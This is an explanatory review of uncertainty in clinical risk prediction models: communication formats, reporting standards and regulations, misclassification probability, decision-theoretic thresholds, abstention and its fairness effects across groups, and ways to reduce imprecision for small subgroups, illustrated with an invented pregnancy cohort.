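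Stating uncertainty in plain words may improve understanding more than giving a margin of error. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two trials, one in the US and one in Norway, in which people judged how sure they could be that wearing glasses affects the chance of catching covid-19. In the US, a plain-language statement of uncertainty raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 37%. In Norway, among people who saw no such statement, adding a margin of error changed the share only from 43% to 46%, although the 95% interval for the difference ran from −12 to 20 percentage points. The question was about evidence from a trial, so the results may not apply to a patient's own risk.

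However, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that a verbal statement such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" can produce more distrust than a numerical range, though the effects seem small. People may also respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. If so, patients from poorly represented groups would tend to receive the least welcome estimates, because their ranges tend to be wide, and a developer who wanted a popular tool would have a reason to leave out those patients' ranges.

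### Comparing the formats

The table shows how four formats might describe the 15% risk of a woman of 46 in the invented cohort. The numbers are illustrative.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | "Your risk is about 15%, but it could be anywhere from 6% to 33%." | Readers may think that every value in the range is equally likely |
| Distribution | A curve with its peak near 15% and a long tail beyond 30% | It takes time and some training to read |
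| Number of similar patients | "This risk is effectively based on 30 patients like you." | It does not show how far off the risk might be |
| Plain warning | "We have too little data on women of your age to be sure of this risk." | It does not show how large the uncertainty is |

An interval can also be stated as frequencies. For breast cancer patients with a predicted risk of 80%, Riley and colleagues suggest saying that among 100 people with the same estimated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence within five years. That range comes from a calibration curve, so it is not specific to the patient's age.

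Thomassen and colleagues propose the number of similar patients as a more intuitive alternative, with wording like that in the table. They call for studies of whether it helps doctors and patients communicate. The number can mislead when the model is wrong. A doctor using the straight-line model would tell the woman of 46 that her estimate is based on about 670 patients like her, instead of 30.

Of the four formats, only a plain warning can let a patient know that nobody has tested the model on people like her, because the other three are calculated from the model itself.

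Clinicians seem to want both detail about uncertainty and simple signals. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, one doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals, but others wanted information they could take in at a glance. Clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought violin plots, which show a whole distribution, communicated predictions well, but that the system would still need to notify them when not to trust it.

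A format for reporting uncertainty is better tested by whether users trust the aid less when it is likely to be wrong, because greater trust alone does not prove that the format works. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* compared two versions of a pill-recognition aid, one of which displayed an uncertainty plot. Pharmacists who saw the plot trusted the aid more at the end of the experiment, but their average trust over the whole experiment was not significantly higher. The difference at the end was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

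For pregnancy models, a reasonable default would be to show clinicians the interval and a warning for poorly represented or untested groups, and to let patients choose how much detail they want. No experiment has shown that this works best. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a 2013 guide for people who write decision aids, described the best ways to communicate uncertainty as "only beginning to be understood", and the 2021 decision-aid guidance that Riley and colleagues quote still leaves the question open.

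### What reporting standards ask for

TRIPOD is the main guideline for reporting prediction models. Thomassen and colleagues point out that its 2015 version specifies no measure of uncertainty for individual predictions. The 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning as well as regression. Under item 23a, researchers should "report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups".

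This would fill in the calibration row of the blank table, but not the rows on interval widths. A developer could therefore follow item 23a exactly without reporting that individual risk estimates are far less certain for women aged 45 and over.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging prediction studies, not a reporting checklist. Reviewers use it to assess how well researchers developed a model, the risk of bias in its evaluation and whether the model applies to the patients in question. Riley and colleagues argue that reviewers using the original PROBAST should rate a model as at high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, especially without good external validation. Applying that rule to each subgroup would also identify models that give precise estimates for most patients but very uncertain ones for a few.

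STANDING Together has published recommendations for the creators and users of health datasets. It advises users to identify "contextualised groups of interest", which are groups that could be at risk of harm in the setting concerned, and to examine how well a system performs for them. A maternal age band could be such a group. Like TRIPOD+AI, the recommendations emphasise performance rather than the uncertainty of each patient's risk.

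### What laws and regulators require

Legal duties depend on where a hospital is and on whether the law treats the model as a medical device. Authorities have proposed changes to several of the rules, so the table gives the date of each step, and developers should check for later amendments.

| Rule | Dated status | Accuracy by subgroup | Uncertainty of individual risks by subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
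| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft issued January 2025 | Recommended | Not required |
| US non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Duties for decision tools from May 2025 | No specific report required | Not required |
| US health-software transparency rule (HTI-1) | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 | Information on validity and fairness | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Device duties due August 2027; delay to August 2028 proposed November 2025 | Required "when appropriate" | Not required |
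| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applied from May 2021; revision proposed December 2025 | No explicit general requirement | Not required |
| UK medical device regulations | Stronger monitoring duties in Great Britain from June 2025 | No explicit general requirement | Not required |

In its draft guidance, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends what developers should submit when a device includes AI and how they should manage the device throughout its life. FDA guidance is not binding, but developers have good reason to follow it when seeking authorisation. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device.

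A separate FDA guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), is already final. A change control plan describes modifications that a developer intends to make after authorisation. Such a plan could help with small subgroups, for instance if a developer planned to retrain a pregnancy model as records of older mothers accumulated.

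The American non-discrimination rule applies to hospitals that receive federal health funding, and age is one of the characteristics it covers. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use such characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. These tools include models that use maternal age. The rule does not require hospitals to calculate calibration or interval widths for each age band, although both would help them judge the risk.

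The transparency rule requires developers of certified health-record software to give users information about any predictive tool they supply, including how they assessed its validity and fairness.

The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. The instructions must then describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. This is the most direct subgroup requirement in the table, but "when appropriate" leaves it unclear which groups the instructions must cover. The EU and UK device rules require clinical evidence for the intended patients, so a regulator could ask for evidence on older mothers if a developer claimed that a model worked at every age.

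## Acting on uncertain estimates

Suppose a clinic looks after the invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies and offers extra monitoring to every woman whose predicted risk of the complication is 10% or more. The model with one term per age band puts all women under 40 below this threshold and the other 400 at or above it. A doctor with a 46-year-old patient sees a risk of 15% with an interval of 6.1% to 32.5%. Should the doctor act on the 15%, look for more information first, or ignore the model? (All figures for this cohort are illustrative.)

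### The probability of misclassification

A patient's uncertainty distribution shows how plausible each possible value of her risk is. The probability of misclassification is the share of this distribution on the wrong side of the risk threshold. When Riley and colleagues plan a study, they assume a true risk for the patient, and the wrong side is the one that does not contain it. A clinic with a finished model has to use the estimated risk to determine which side is wrong.

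For a logistic regression, the calculation takes one line:

probability of misclassification = Φ(−|logit(risk) − logit(threshold)| / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For women of 45 and over, the estimate is −1.73 on the log-odds scale and the threshold is −2.20. The estimate is 0.46 above the threshold, or about 0.9 standard errors, and 18% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.9 standard deviations below its mean.

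| Maternal age | Risk | 95% interval | Standard errors from the threshold | Probability of misclassification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 8% | 5.7–11.1% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 20–34 | 6% | 5.5–6.6% | 11.5 | under 0.01% |
| 35–39 | 7% | 5.8–8.4% | 4.0 | under 0.01% |
| 40–44 | 10% | 7.3–13.5% | 0 | 50% |
| 45 and over | 15% | 6.1–32.5% | 0.9 | 18% |

Women aged 40–44 are the most likely to be put on the wrong side of the threshold, even though their interval is only about a quarter as wide as the one for the oldest women. Their estimated risk is exactly at the threshold, so half of its distribution is on each side.

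The foot-ulcer model shows the same pattern. With a sample of 453 patients and a treatment threshold of 6%, patients with all three risk factors have a very wide interval but almost no chance of misclassification. Patients whose only risk factor is insensitivity have an estimated risk of 6.3%, and much of the uncertainty distribution around that estimate lies below 6%. If the treatment were costly or had serious side effects, doctors might prefer a threshold of 20%. The patients whose classification is in doubt would then include those with a risk of about 13%. Riley and colleagues calculate that narrowing these patients' intervals to 15 percentage points would require a sample of 1,224.

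More data lowers the average probability of misclassification. In the kidney injury model without ethnicity, the average falls from 13% with 511 patients to 2.2% with 20,413. The highest probability for any patient is 50% at both sample sizes, because some patients always have a risk very close to the threshold.

Like the interval, this probability is only as reliable as the model. The straight-line model estimates a 46-year-old woman's risk at 8.4%, so she would not get the monitoring. Her calculated probability of misclassification would be about 9%, but her true risk is 15%, so the decision is certainly wrong.

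### Acting on the mean risk

According to standard decision theory, the doctor should act on the mean of the uncertainty distribution, however wide it is. The reasoning starts from what a threshold means. A clinic that monitors women at a risk of 10% or more is treating the benefit of monitoring a woman who would have the complication as nine times the harm of monitoring a woman who would not. If that harm counts as one unit, the expected gain from monitoring a woman with risk p is:

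9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

The gain is zero at a risk of 10% and rises linearly with risk. If a woman's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the gain is either −0.5 or 1.5 units, which averages 0.5. A woman whose risk is definitely 15% has the same expected gain, because the expected gain depends only on the mean of the risk distribution and not on its spread.

The mean of a patient's uncertainty distribution can differ from the model's risk estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were 5% or more. The model estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, so the better decision is no biopsy. They expect such reversals mainly when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is very lopsided.

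For the woman of 46, the correction instead raises the estimate. Her distribution has a long upper tail, which raises the mean from 15% to about 16%. Both figures are above 10%, so the doctor should offer the monitoring. The expected gain is about 61 units per 100 such women. If the model had estimated 9.5% for her age band, the mean would have been about 10.8%, and accounting for uncertainty would have changed the decision from no monitoring to monitoring.

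In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) use a choice between two buses to make the general argument for acting on uncertain estimates. One bus gets a traveller to the train on time in 70% of trips and the other in 67%, and the difference is far from statistically significant. The traveller should still take the first bus, because they have to choose one and no evidence favours the second.

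They apply this reasoning to whether doctors should use a model at all. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, a prostate cancer model with a threshold of 10% would spare a net 9 men per 100 a biopsy. The improvement over giving every man a biopsy just misses statistical significance. Demonstrating it reliably would take a study four or five times as large, or about 20 times as large at a threshold of 7.5%. Meanwhile, men would keep having biopsies the model could have spared them.

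The argument assumes that the uncertainty distribution is about right, which is not true of the straight-line model. It also assumes that the threshold reflects the patient's own view of the benefits and harms, and that the doctor has to decide now.

### When to get more information

Vickers and colleagues think uncertainty matters for judging how much confidence a decision deserves and whether more research is worthwhile. They would use the model with the highest expected benefit straight away, even if the interval around that estimate included a clear possibility of harm. In that case, they would also collect more validation data.

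Riley and colleagues extend this argument from models to single patients. If 60% of a patient's distribution lies on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other, the doctor may want more information before acting. By this standard, the 46-year-old's result is fairly conclusive, at 82% to 18%, while a 42-year-old's is as inconclusive as possible, with half the distribution on each side.

However, the split does not show how much harm a mistake would do. Most of the 46-year-old's distribution below the threshold lies between 6% and 10%, where unnecessary monitoring does little net harm. Averaged over the whole distribution, knowing the exact risk for her age band would add about 4 units per 100 women to the expected gain of 61. For women aged 40–44, it would add about 6 units per 100, and there are twelve times as many of them. Vickers and colleagues note that information is most valuable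 when the possible outcomes vary widely and many patients are affected. In this cohort, the number of patients matters more than the variation in outcomes, so research into the risk at 40–44 would be far more valuable in total.

A test that distinguishes between women of the same age could be much more useful than a precise average. Suppose a blood test could divide women of 46 into a larger group with a 5% risk and a smaller one with a 40% risk, while the average stayed at 15%. Monitoring only the higher-risk group would then add about 36 units per 100 women.

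Both arguments imply that the doctor should offer the woman of 46 the monitoring now, and order a further test if a useful one exists. Waiting for a better estimate of the average risk at her age makes little sense, because she will give birth long before a hospital can collect enough records to narrow the interval much.

### Withholding a prediction

Another option is to abstain, for example by withholding every prediction whose 95% interval crosses the threshold. In the invented cohort, this rule removes the predictions for women under 20 or over 39, who make up 8% of the cohort and have 11% of the complications.

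Fanconi and colleagues applied the same criterion to cancer patients starting chemotherapy, with a threshold of 20%, and suggested getting more information about the patients it identified. Predictions in that study were more uncertain for Black patients, so the criterion may well have identified them more often.

Barreñada and colleagues suggest a different minimum, an effective sample size of 10 patients. This rule would withhold no predictions in the invented cohort, where the lowest effective sample size is 30. It would withhold at least half of the random forest's predictions for heart attack patients, where the median was 4. So the choice of rule can matter more than the decision to let a model withhold predictions.

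Whether abstention helps depends on what happens next. The table compares using the model with two simple fallbacks, in the same units as before:

| Maternal age | Women | Complications | Gain from using the model | Gain if no prediction means no monitoring | Gain if no prediction means monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 400 | 32 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| 40–44 | 370 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
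| 45 and over | 30 | 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Withholding uncertain predictions does no better than using them, whether the clinic then monitors none of the women without a prediction or all of them. If it monitors none, the 400 women aged 40 and over lose monitoring they would otherwise have received. They lose the most, because monitoring benefits them on average. If it monitors all, it reaches 32 more women under 20 who would have a complication, but it also monitors 368 who would not.

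Abstention protects these women only if it leads to something better than the model, such as a further test or an assessment by a doctor who knows relevant facts that the model does not use. But a doctor may have seen even fewer of these women than the data include. At American rates, a doctor who attends 160 births a year would see a woman of 45 or over about once every two years. Abstention is also safer when the estimate is probably wrong as well as imprecise, for instance if nobody has tested the model on women of that age. It is most harmful where a patient needs a score above the threshold to get a referral or treatment.

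### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Jones and colleagues reported in 2020 that abstention tends to magnify existing differences in accuracy between groups. It can even make predictions less accurate for the group whose predictions were already the least accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A model classifies 900 patients from a large group with 90% accuracy and 100 patients from a small group with 70% accuracy, and the developer withholds the least confident predictions:

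- In the large group, most mistakes are cases where the model was unsure. Withholding 180 predictions removes 72 of the 90 mistakes, and accuracy rises to 97.5%.
- In the small group, many mistakes are confident, because the model applies patterns that hold only in the large group. Withholding 40 predictions removes just 8 of the 30 mistakes, and accuracy falls to 63%.

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, but the small group loses twice as large a share of its predictions as the large group, and its remaining predictions are worse than before. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would consider the rule a success.

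The straight-line model could cause a similar problem. With a hundred times as many pregnancies, its interval at age 46 would lie entirely below 10%, so the abstention rule would not withhold the prediction. As a result, 3,000 women with a true risk of 15% would not receive the monitoring.

Jones and colleagues also found that abstention improved accuracy in every group when the model started out about equally accurate for all of them. Later work looked for more general conditions. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that abstention improves performance for every group if the model satisfies sufficiency, which means that once the model's output is known, a patient's group gives no further information about the outcome. For example, women with a predicted risk of 15% would need to have the complication equally often at every age. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*,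 Shah and colleagues (2021) found the same danger for minority groups when models predict quantities instead of categories. Their remedy is similar and requires both the predictions and their stated uncertainty to be calibrated across groups. With only 30 women aged 45 and over, a developer could not show that a model meets either condition.

Another approach is to consider fairness when deciding which predictions to withhold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this on income predictions. When the model withheld predictions only because they were uncertain, its false-negative rates (the share of positive cases it missed) differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. When it also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair, the largest gap fell to 20 points. A stricter setting made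 the rates nearly equal but allowed the model to withhold more predictions.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods for relying on confidence scores and checking fairness only for broad groups. It proposes withholding a yes-or-no prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both answers. Small groups would then not lose predictions merely for being small, but they would have little protection against estimates based on very few patients.

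*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could abuse abstention by using uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would rather not serve. Publishing the share of predictions withheld in each age band, and what happened to the patients concerned, would make this easier to detect.

### Abstention by age in intensive care

Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) report results with abstention for different age groups in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*. Their model, MedCertAIn, uses chest X-rays and the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. It is a Bayesian neural network trained to make less certain predictions for corrupted data and for patients whose X-rays and records seem inconsistent. They compared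 it with MedFuse, an ordinary network with the same basic structure, on 1,242 test patients.

The researchers withheld from 0% to 99% of the predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and calculated the AUC for the remaining patients at each abstention rate. They call the average of these AUCs the selective AUC.

| Age | MedFuse, AUC for all patients | MedFuse, selective AUC | MedCertAIn, AUC for all patients | MedCertAIn, selective AUC |
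| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–45 | 0.803 | 0.559 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| 45–60 | 0.788 | 0.554 | 0.811 | 0.730 |
| Over 60 | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.863 |

The researchers emphasise that MedCertAIn did better than MedFuse in every age group on both measures. But abstention raised MedCertAIn's AUC only for patients over 60 and lowered it for the two younger groups. The gap in AUC between the oldest and youngest patients grew from less than 0.01 to 0.14. The AUC over all ages rose from 0.835 to 0.857, so the overall result does not show the decline among younger patients. This resembles the pattern that Jones and colleagues described, although here the older patients benefited.

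The size of the gap is uncertain. At the highest abstention rate, only about 12 of the 1,242 patients would remain, too few for a meaningful AUC even before dividing them by age. The published standard errors reflect only variation between random seeds, not the uncertainty from having so few patients. A lower AUC also does not prove that the risk estimates are worse, since the remaining patients may have more similar risks.

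The choice of uncertainty measure also affects which patients receive predictions. MedCertAIn ranks patients by the entropy of the predicted risk, which is highest when that risk is 50% and combines epistemic uncertainty with chance. In the invented cohort, entropy would rank a woman of 46 with a 15% risk as more uncertain than a woman of 28 with a 6% risk, even if both risks were exactly right. A clinic that abstained when entropy was high would tend to withhold predictions for the patients at highest risk, who may need attention most. Lechuga López and colleagues say that their subgroup results do not establish fairness, and that a hospital would have to choose its own abstention rate based on the acceptable risk and the staff available to review cases.

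### Abstention in preterm birth triage

*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji and Oyewusi, 2026) tested abstention in pregnancy, using 300 recordings of the womb's electrical activity from a hospital in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Thirty-eight of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. The researchers kept all data from each recording together, so the model could not score well by recognising a recording it had already seen.

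One study of preterm birth prediction used conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each outcome and a coverage target of 90%. If a woman's prediction set contained both "term" and "preterm", the model abstained and referred her for clinical assessment. This happened for 72.7% of predictions. The other 27.3% gave a single answer, which was correct 62.4% of the time.

Coverage was 89.7%, almost exactly on target, but most of it came from prediction sets that contained both outcomes and so could not be wrong. Always predicting "term" would be right 87.3% of the time, which is a fairer baseline for the 62.4% than the one the paper uses. The paper's baseline is the 12.7% of pregnancies that ended in preterm birth, which makes the 62.4% look impressive.

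The model's AUC was 0.493, no better than chance. With these thresholds, a model with no information would give a single answer for about 20% of women and be right about half the time, which is not far from the actual result. Abstention meant that most women did not receive a worthless prediction, but it could not make the remaining predictions useful. The study included only 38 preterm births, far too few to measure reliably how abstention affects women of different ages.

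## Whether unequal uncertainty is unfair, and what reduces it

In the invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, the risk estimate for a woman of 28 comes from the records of 7,600 women, and the estimate for a woman of 46 comes from 30. (All figures for this cohort are illustrative.) Someone who thinks this is unfair to the older woman could argue as follows:

1. Risk estimates steer care.
2. Less precise estimates put more patients on the wrong side of a risk threshold.
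3. Those patients lose some of the benefit of care.
4. Developers could avoid the difference in precision at a reasonable cost.
5. It is therefore unfair to leave the difference in place.

### From an imprecise estimate to a lost benefit

Clinicians do not always base care on the model's estimate. A clinic might give every woman over 45 extra monitoring, whatever the model predicts. An error in a woman's estimate would then not affect her monitoring, though it could still affect other decisions, such as when to induce labour. This protection would also disappear if the clinic replaced its rule with the model. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) points out that fair health outcomes do not prove that a model is fair, because the way a hospital uses the model may compensate for its faults.

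The risk of misclassification also depends on how far a group's true risk is from the threshold, as the earlier example of women aged 40–44 showed. Among groups at the same distance, those with less precise estimates are more likely to be misclassified. Suppose a group's true risk is 15% and the threshold is 10%. If the model estimates that risk from 30 women, it puts the group below the threshold whenever two or fewer of them have the complication, which happens in about 15% of samples. An estimate from 7,600 women would practically never fall below the threshold. In the banded model, such an error affects every woman aged 45 and over, because they all share one estimate.

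Patients can lose much more from misclassification when their group has little data. With plenty of data, the model rarely misclassifies a group unless its true risk is close to the threshold, where the benefits and harms of acting nearly balance. With 7,600 women, for example, it would rarely misclassify a group whose true risk was more than 0.7 percentage points from the 10% threshold. If unnecessary monitoring loses 1 unit and necessary monitoring gains 9, as before, a woman with a risk of 10.7% who missed the monitoring would lose an expected 0.07 units. With 30 women, the model would still misclassify a group with a true risk of 20% in about 4% of samples, and each woman who missed the monitoring as a result would lose an expected 1 unit.

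The loss also depends on how a mistake affects the patient. Hoche and colleagues found that a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care missed more cases among patients under 65. They considered this acceptable in principle, because a missed warning was less dangerous for younger patients.

### Whether better data could close the gap

A group that makes up 0.3% of pregnancies will make up about 0.3% of any representative dataset. But precision depends on the number of women in the group, not their share of the dataset. In the kidney injury example, Riley and colleagues found that concerns about unfairness diminished when they used all 20,413 records, although Asian patients were still 2% of the total. In the invented cohort, 261 women aged 45 and over would be enough to estimate their log-odds as precisely as those of women aged 40–44. American women aged 45 and over have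 that many births in less than nine days.

The objection is much stronger for rare outcomes. At the Swedish stillbirth rate, it would take about 12,000 births to women of 45 and over to observe 100 stillbirths, and women of that age have fewer births than that in the United States each year.

More data also cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty. In part 3 of their series, Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts how many litres of air a child can forcefully breathe out. With data from 654 children, the 95% interval was on average 0.124 litres wide for the mean result of children with the same characteristics, and 1.634 litres wide for a single child's result. A sample of 100 million children would narrow the second interval only to 1.629 litres. If outcomes are harder to predict in one group than in another, some of the difference in uncertainty will remain. Hoche and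 colleagues do not consider such a difference unfair, but think developers should document it.

### Whether an avoidable gap is unfair

An imprecise model may still be better for older women than no model, so continuing to use it does not obviously wrong them. Hoche and colleagues add that minor differences need no correction. If a hospital sees very few patients from the affected group, a correction that makes the model less accurate overall may do more harm than good.

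However, the comparison with no model only justifies using the model, and does not excuse failing to improve it. Adding up total harm also tends to favour large groups, because harm to 30 women rarely outweighs harm to 7,600. Collecting more records of older mothers avoids this trade-off, since it does not make the estimates for younger women worse.

Whether unequal uncertainty is unfair depends a lot on the goal. Hoche and colleagues distinguish an egalitarian goal, minimising the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, from a maximin goal, doing as well as possible for the worst-served group. A developer could reduce the gap in precision by discarding records until every age band had 30 women, but nobody would benefit. Similarly, in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, setting a separate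 threshold for each group often narrowed the gaps in error rates by making the rates worse for every group compared.

The argument is therefore more convincing as a case for better estimates for older women than for equally certain estimates across ages. It is strongest when their care depends on the estimate, a plausible error would move the estimate across the decision threshold, and enough records exist to improve it.

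### Equal precision, calibration, error rates and outcomes

People who call a model fair may mean that it has equal precision, equal calibration or equal error rates across groups, or that it leads to equal health outcomes. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another:

| Equal across groups | Unequal across groups | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Calibration | The model without age gives every woman a risk of 6.4% and the same interval, but the true risk at 45 and over is 15%. |
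| Calibration | Precision | The banded model is right on average in every age band, but its intervals are 1 point wide at 20–34 and 26 points wide at 45 and over. |
| Calibration | Error rates | A model with exact risks flags 34% of complications among women under 35 and 64% among older women. |
| Error rates | Health outcomes | A model flags 60% of complications in both a city and a rural area, but only half of the flagged rural women can travel to the extra appointments. |
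| Health outcomes | Error rates | A model misses more complications among women over 45, but the clinic monitors all of them anyway. |

Hoche and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, so developers have to choose a measure that suits the clinical task. For a condition that needs immediate treatment, for example, equal rates of missed cases may matter more than equal rates of false alarms.

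Riley and colleagues designed their method to help researchers obtain precise estimates for every subgroup, but they accept that such estimates "do not necessarily lead to health equity".

### Fairness measures based on uncertainty

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose that a model is fair if its uncertainty is the same in every group. They divide the average uncertainty in one group by the average in another, and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. They do this separately for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. (They use "model uncertainty" for all epistemic uncertainty.)

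They trained Bayesian neural networks on three small artificial datasets to show that accuracy and uncertainty can give opposite answers:

| Dataset | Accuracy in the two groups | Ratio of epistemic uncertainty | Ratio of aleatoric uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% and 95% | 1.01 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 95% and 95% | 2.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 74% and 93% | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Checking only accuracy would miss the differences in the first two datasets, and checking only uncertainty would miss the difference in the third. The ratios compare variances, so a ratio of 2.75 means the standard deviation was about 1.7 times as large.

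The measure is harder to interpret on real data. In the COMPAS records of American criminal defendants, the model predicted reoffending with similar accuracy for Black and White people (70% and 68%). Epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black people, although the data included more Black people than White people. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that the records may be biased or unbalanced.

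The risk scale is a simpler explanation for the gap. The measure of aleatoric uncertainty is essentially the average of p(1−p), which was 1.46 times as high for Black defendants. If the predictions varied equally in log-odds, that difference alone would make the epistemic variance about 2.1 times as high, more than the observed 1.55. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests the gap may not reflect a lack of knowledge about Black defendants.

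Ratios also become extreme when the denominator is close to zero. In an income dataset, the ratio of epistemic uncertainty between Black and White people was 151, although the uncertainty was tiny in both groups.

The invented cohort shows two further problems. Even if every predicted risk were exactly right, aleatoric uncertainty would be 2.3 times as high at 45 and over as at 20–34, because a 15% risk is closer to 50% than a 6% risk is. The model would count as unfair even though there was nothing to correct. The ratio for epistemic uncertainty would be about 570 for the banded model but exactly 1 for the model without age, so a developer could pass the test by dropping age. That would give older women a much less accurate estimate.

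Kuzucu and colleagues warn that training a model to produce similar uncertainty estimates across groups would not necessarily change the actual uncertainties. The ratios are useful for finding groups that need investigation, but they are a poor target for training.

### Planning the sample size for each subgroup

In part 2 of their series, Riley and colleagues plan a study to predict whether breast cancer will return within five years in patients taking the drug tamoxifen. They assume that doctors might consider chemotherapy at a risk of 20% or more. To estimate how precise the predictions would be, they used data from 220 earlier patients.

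The recommended minimum sample of 355 patients would give intervals averaging 23 percentage points wide and an average probability of misclassification of 5.7%. But among patients with a true risk of 30% or less, for whom the decision about chemotherapy is most sensitive, the probability would be 18%. If patients and doctors wanted intervals narrower than 20 points for everyone in this lower-risk group, the sample would need about 920 patients, which would reduce the group's probability of misclassification to 12%.

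They also checked what 920 patients would mean for women before and after menopause:

| | Before menopause | After menopause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the earlier patients | 26% | 74% |
| Mean interval width (points) | 14 | 13 |
| Mean error in the risk (points) | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Mean probability of misclassification | 5.9% | 3.0% |

Riley and colleagues conclude that the differences are small and unlikely to raise important fairness concerns. That seems reasonable, but premenopausal women are twice as likely as postmenopausal women to be on the wrong side of the threshold, although their intervals are almost as narrow. A shortage of data probably explains little of this. The assumed model gives women a lower risk before menopause, other things being equal, so more premenopausal women probably have risks close to 20%. Making the intervals equally wide would not remove the difference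 in how often the two groups are on the wrong side.

The calculation gives an expected result rather than an observed one. The earlier patients, diagnosed between 1984 and 1989, included only about 57 premenopausal women. The result also depends on the data used. With synthetic records that imitated the same patients, the probability of misclassification in the lower-risk group was 16% instead of 12%.

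If a plan shows that one group's estimates will be too imprecise, researchers can collect more data, restrict the model to other groups, simplify it, or report the problem.

### Oversampling and pooling

Researchers can recruit extra patients from a small group, which takes far fewer new records than enlarging the whole sample. Riley and colleagues caution that such a sample no longer represents the population, so developers need to recalibrate the model's overall risk. The distortion matters most if the model leaves out the characteristic that guided recruitment. If the model left out age, for example, the extra older women would raise everyone's estimated risk.

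In machine learning, oversampling often means reusing the records of a small group during training. This gives the group more weight but adds no patients. If a developer copied the records of the 30 oldest women 250 times and treated the copies as new patients, the usual formula would give a falsely narrow interval of 14.2% to 15.8% instead of 6.1% to 32.5%.

Pooling records from several hospitals or national registers reduces estimation uncertainty by adding real patients. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, suggest ways to combine data without gathering all the records in one place, but did not test them. Pooling can also hide differences between settings. A model that averaged the very different Swedish and Turkish rates of preterm birth among women of 45 and over would probably be wrong in both countries.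 Developers could let the estimated risk differ between countries, perhaps with partial pooling, but each country would then need enough older mothers of its own.

### Transfer from a larger population

Transfer learning adapts a model trained on a population with plenty of data to a population with little. Wei, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations*, tested this with pregnancy data from India, Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia. They trained a neural network on the Asian records and adapted it to the African records, then did the reverse.

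The method is meant for settings where researchers have only published results about the target population. A logistic regression from that population gives each woman in the original data a predicted probability, and the network then adjusts part of itself to match these probabilities. The table shows AUCs in the target population for three of the six outcomes:

| Transfer and outcome | Original network | Adapted network | Logistic regression alone |
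| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia to Africa, stillbirth | 0.738 | 0.879 | 0.831 |
| Asia to Africa, preterm birth | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.645 |
| Asia to Africa, newborn death | 0.585 | 0.665 | 0.619 |
| Africa to Asia, stillbirth | 0.946 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Africa to Asia, preterm birth | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| Africa to Asia, newborn death | 0.693 | 0.868 | 0.858 |

Adaptation improved the AUC for all six outcomes in both directions. But in the Asian data, the logistic regression alone did almost as well for these three outcomes, so the network trained on African women added little. The regression also provided unusually good evidence about the target population, because Wei and colleagues fitted it to 75% of the target records rather than taking it from earlier publications. They acknowledge that the shared study protocol made the task easier than most real transfers.

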